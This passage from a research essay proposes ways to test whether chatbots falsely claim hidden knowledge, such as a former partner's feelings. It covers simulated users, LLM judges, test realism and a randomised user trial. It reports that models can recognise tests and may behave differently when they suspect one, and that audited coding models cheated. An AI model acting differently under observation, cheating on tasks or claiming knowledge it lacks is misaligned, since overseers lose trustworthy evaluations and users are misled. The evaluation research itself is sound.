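Researchers can fill this gap by adapting Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, which generates test conversations for one chosen behaviour and already includes a test of sycophancy towards delusions. They could replace that behaviour with "states or implies that it knows something it could not have learned from its training, the conversation or its tools". A second test would cover false denials of knowledge. Petri's documentation advises researchers to compare a sample of the judge's scores with their own reading whenever they add a scoring dimension.

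A scenario might begin with the woman asking why a former partner would look at her posts but never write. After a few turns, she thanks the chatbot for "seeing" him so clearly. Later she says it was right about him before, asks what he is feeling tonight, and finally wonders whether to go to his house. The researcher could record the first turn at which the chatbot claims to know his feelings, whether it later withdraws the claim, and whether it gives her any useful help. A single average score would barely distinguish a mistake the chatbot corrects in its next message from one that leads her to go to his house.

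### Unrealistic users and judges with blind spots

A simulated user can behave in ways no person would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, got into an ambulance and arrived at the hospital, apparently chatting throughout with GPT-5, which responded as if this were normal. Someone who reads only the scores might conclude that GPT-5 had handled a crisis well.

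Simulated users in a test also tend to share one personality. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly with Spiral-Bench's seeker but well in another researcher's test with different characters. People who treat a chatbot as an oracle include anxious students, religious believers and people who just want a quick answer, and they won't all escalate in the same way. A test needs several kinds of user. Some should become less convinced during the conversation, so that the test covers whether the chatbot recognizes when a correction has worked.

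People can check whether the scenarios are believable. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) had human raters assess the realism of 904 scenarios on honesty, manipulation and other subjects. Researchers could also take real conversations, with the users' permission, stop each one at a chosen point and have a new model write the next reply. The user's messages would be genuine, but the user couldn't react to the new reply, so this method can't show how the conversation would have continued.

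An LLM judge may share the faults of the model it is judging. If both learned from people who like confident answers, the judge may fail to flag "there's an 85 percent chance he misses you". Using judges from different companies helps, and Petri 2.0 used one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but all three could share the same fault. When Cheng and colleagues compared three companies' models as judges of users' messages, the models agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with people (kappas of 0.62 to 0.65). This suggests that the judgments don't depend much on one model's quirks, but it can't rule out a mistake that all the models make.

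Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two research assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more with the GPT-5 judge than with the other assistant. An AI judge can therefore look reliable partly because people are inconsistent. For claims of hidden knowledge, the developer can reduce the problem by asking the judge a specific question, such as "What information did the chatbot have about this man's feelings?", instead of whether the reply was honest.

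### When the model suspects a test

A chatbot might admit its limits only when it thinks someone is testing it. Many capable models can recognize tests, and some say so in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

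Researchers try to remove clues that a conversation is a test. For Petri 2.0, they added more ordinary detail to the seed instructions and built in a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the target model sees them. Together, the changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. This figure covers only cases where a model stated its suspicion, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unstated suspicion.

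Audits of coding assistants can still often be told apart from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by how hard it was to distinguish audit conversations from real ones. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, the average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the less realistic audits hadn't hidden much cheating. Petri now has an add-on called Dish that runs audits with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

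Questions about horoscopes and former partners may look less like tests than invented opportunities for blackmail do, since thousands of real users ask such questions every day. But a user who credits the chatbot with telepathy, then clairvoyance, then divine authority within 20 turns would probably look like a test. Developers can check whether test results carry over to real use by running the same judge on real conversations, with privacy protections like those in the prevalence studies. If a chatbot corrects 85 percent of false attributions in the test but only 50 percent in real use, the developer should trust the second figure, as long as the judge is equally accurate on both.

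### A trial with users

None of these methods measures how a reply affects a person, though a randomised trial could. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show users' values or what they did afterwards. Cheng and colleagues likewise don't know whether their less oracular replies changed anybody's behaviour.

The researchers would recruit adults who use chatbots and who think that a chatbot can, for example, know what another person secretly feels. Each participant would bring a real question about someone in their life. The chatbot would give everyone similar practical help and wouldn't claim to know the answer. A computer would then assign each person at random to one of four groups:

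| Group | What the participant sees besides the practical help |
|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing |
| Generic notice | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Specific correction | "I can't tell what he feels. I only have what you've told me." |
| Specific correction with a check | The same correction, then a test of whether the chatbot knows a secret number |

For the check, the chatbot would try to guess five secret numbers, each from 1 to 100. A chatbot that is only guessing will get at least one number right for about 5 percent of participants, so everyone should agree beforehand that one success in five doesn't count as evidence of hidden knowledge. The other groups would spend the same few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, because otherwise any advantage of the check might come from the extra time.

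Comparing the specific correction with the generic notice would show whether it is worth training chatbots to address the particular belief. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the check adds anything. It might not, since someone could accept that the chatbot can't read *her* mind but still think it understands *him*.

The main outcome should be what people believe about the AI, which earlier experiments on trust and reliance mostly didn't measure. Participants could rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the chatbot can do each of several things. Half should be things it can do, such as use saved notes, so that researchers can tell whether a correction has made people doubt its real abilities too. A separate survey should ask the questions, because people may change their answers to please the chatbot if it asks them itself.

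To measure reliance, the researchers could give participants 20 factual questions with advice from the chatbot, half of it wrong. They should report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, because a correction that reduced both equally would only have made people more suspicious. Cheng and colleagues also suggest asking people to label some of their own past messages with what they intended and what happened next. These labels could show whether participants acted on an answer about someone's feelings.

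A short questionnaire before and after the conversation would measure distress. The researchers should repeat all the measurements about four weeks later, since a belief may return once the person goes back to their usual chatbot. At the end, everyone should get the specific correction, including the group that had none.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that after four weeks, 40 percent of the group without a correction still believe the chatbot can know someone's private feelings, and that the specific correction reduces this to 30 percent. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

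n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70] ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent *power*, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

Four groups would therefore need about 1,400 people at the end, or about 1,760 at the start if one in five dropped out. If the researchers compared each correction with no correction and used a stricter significance threshold to allow for three comparisons, they would need about 470 people per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 40 to 35 percent, would take nearly 1,500 per group.

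Recruiting 1,760 people who hold the belief could be harder than it sounds, because nobody knows how common it is. If one volunteer in ten held it, the researchers would have to screen about 17,600 people. Loosening the entry rules would make recruitment easier, but would admit many people whose beliefs needed little correction.

For ethical reasons, the researchers would probably have to exclude anyone who seemed delusional or in crisis, so the results wouldn't apply to the people at greatest risk. The trial could also miss rare harm among participants. If none of the 350 people in a group came to serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 100.
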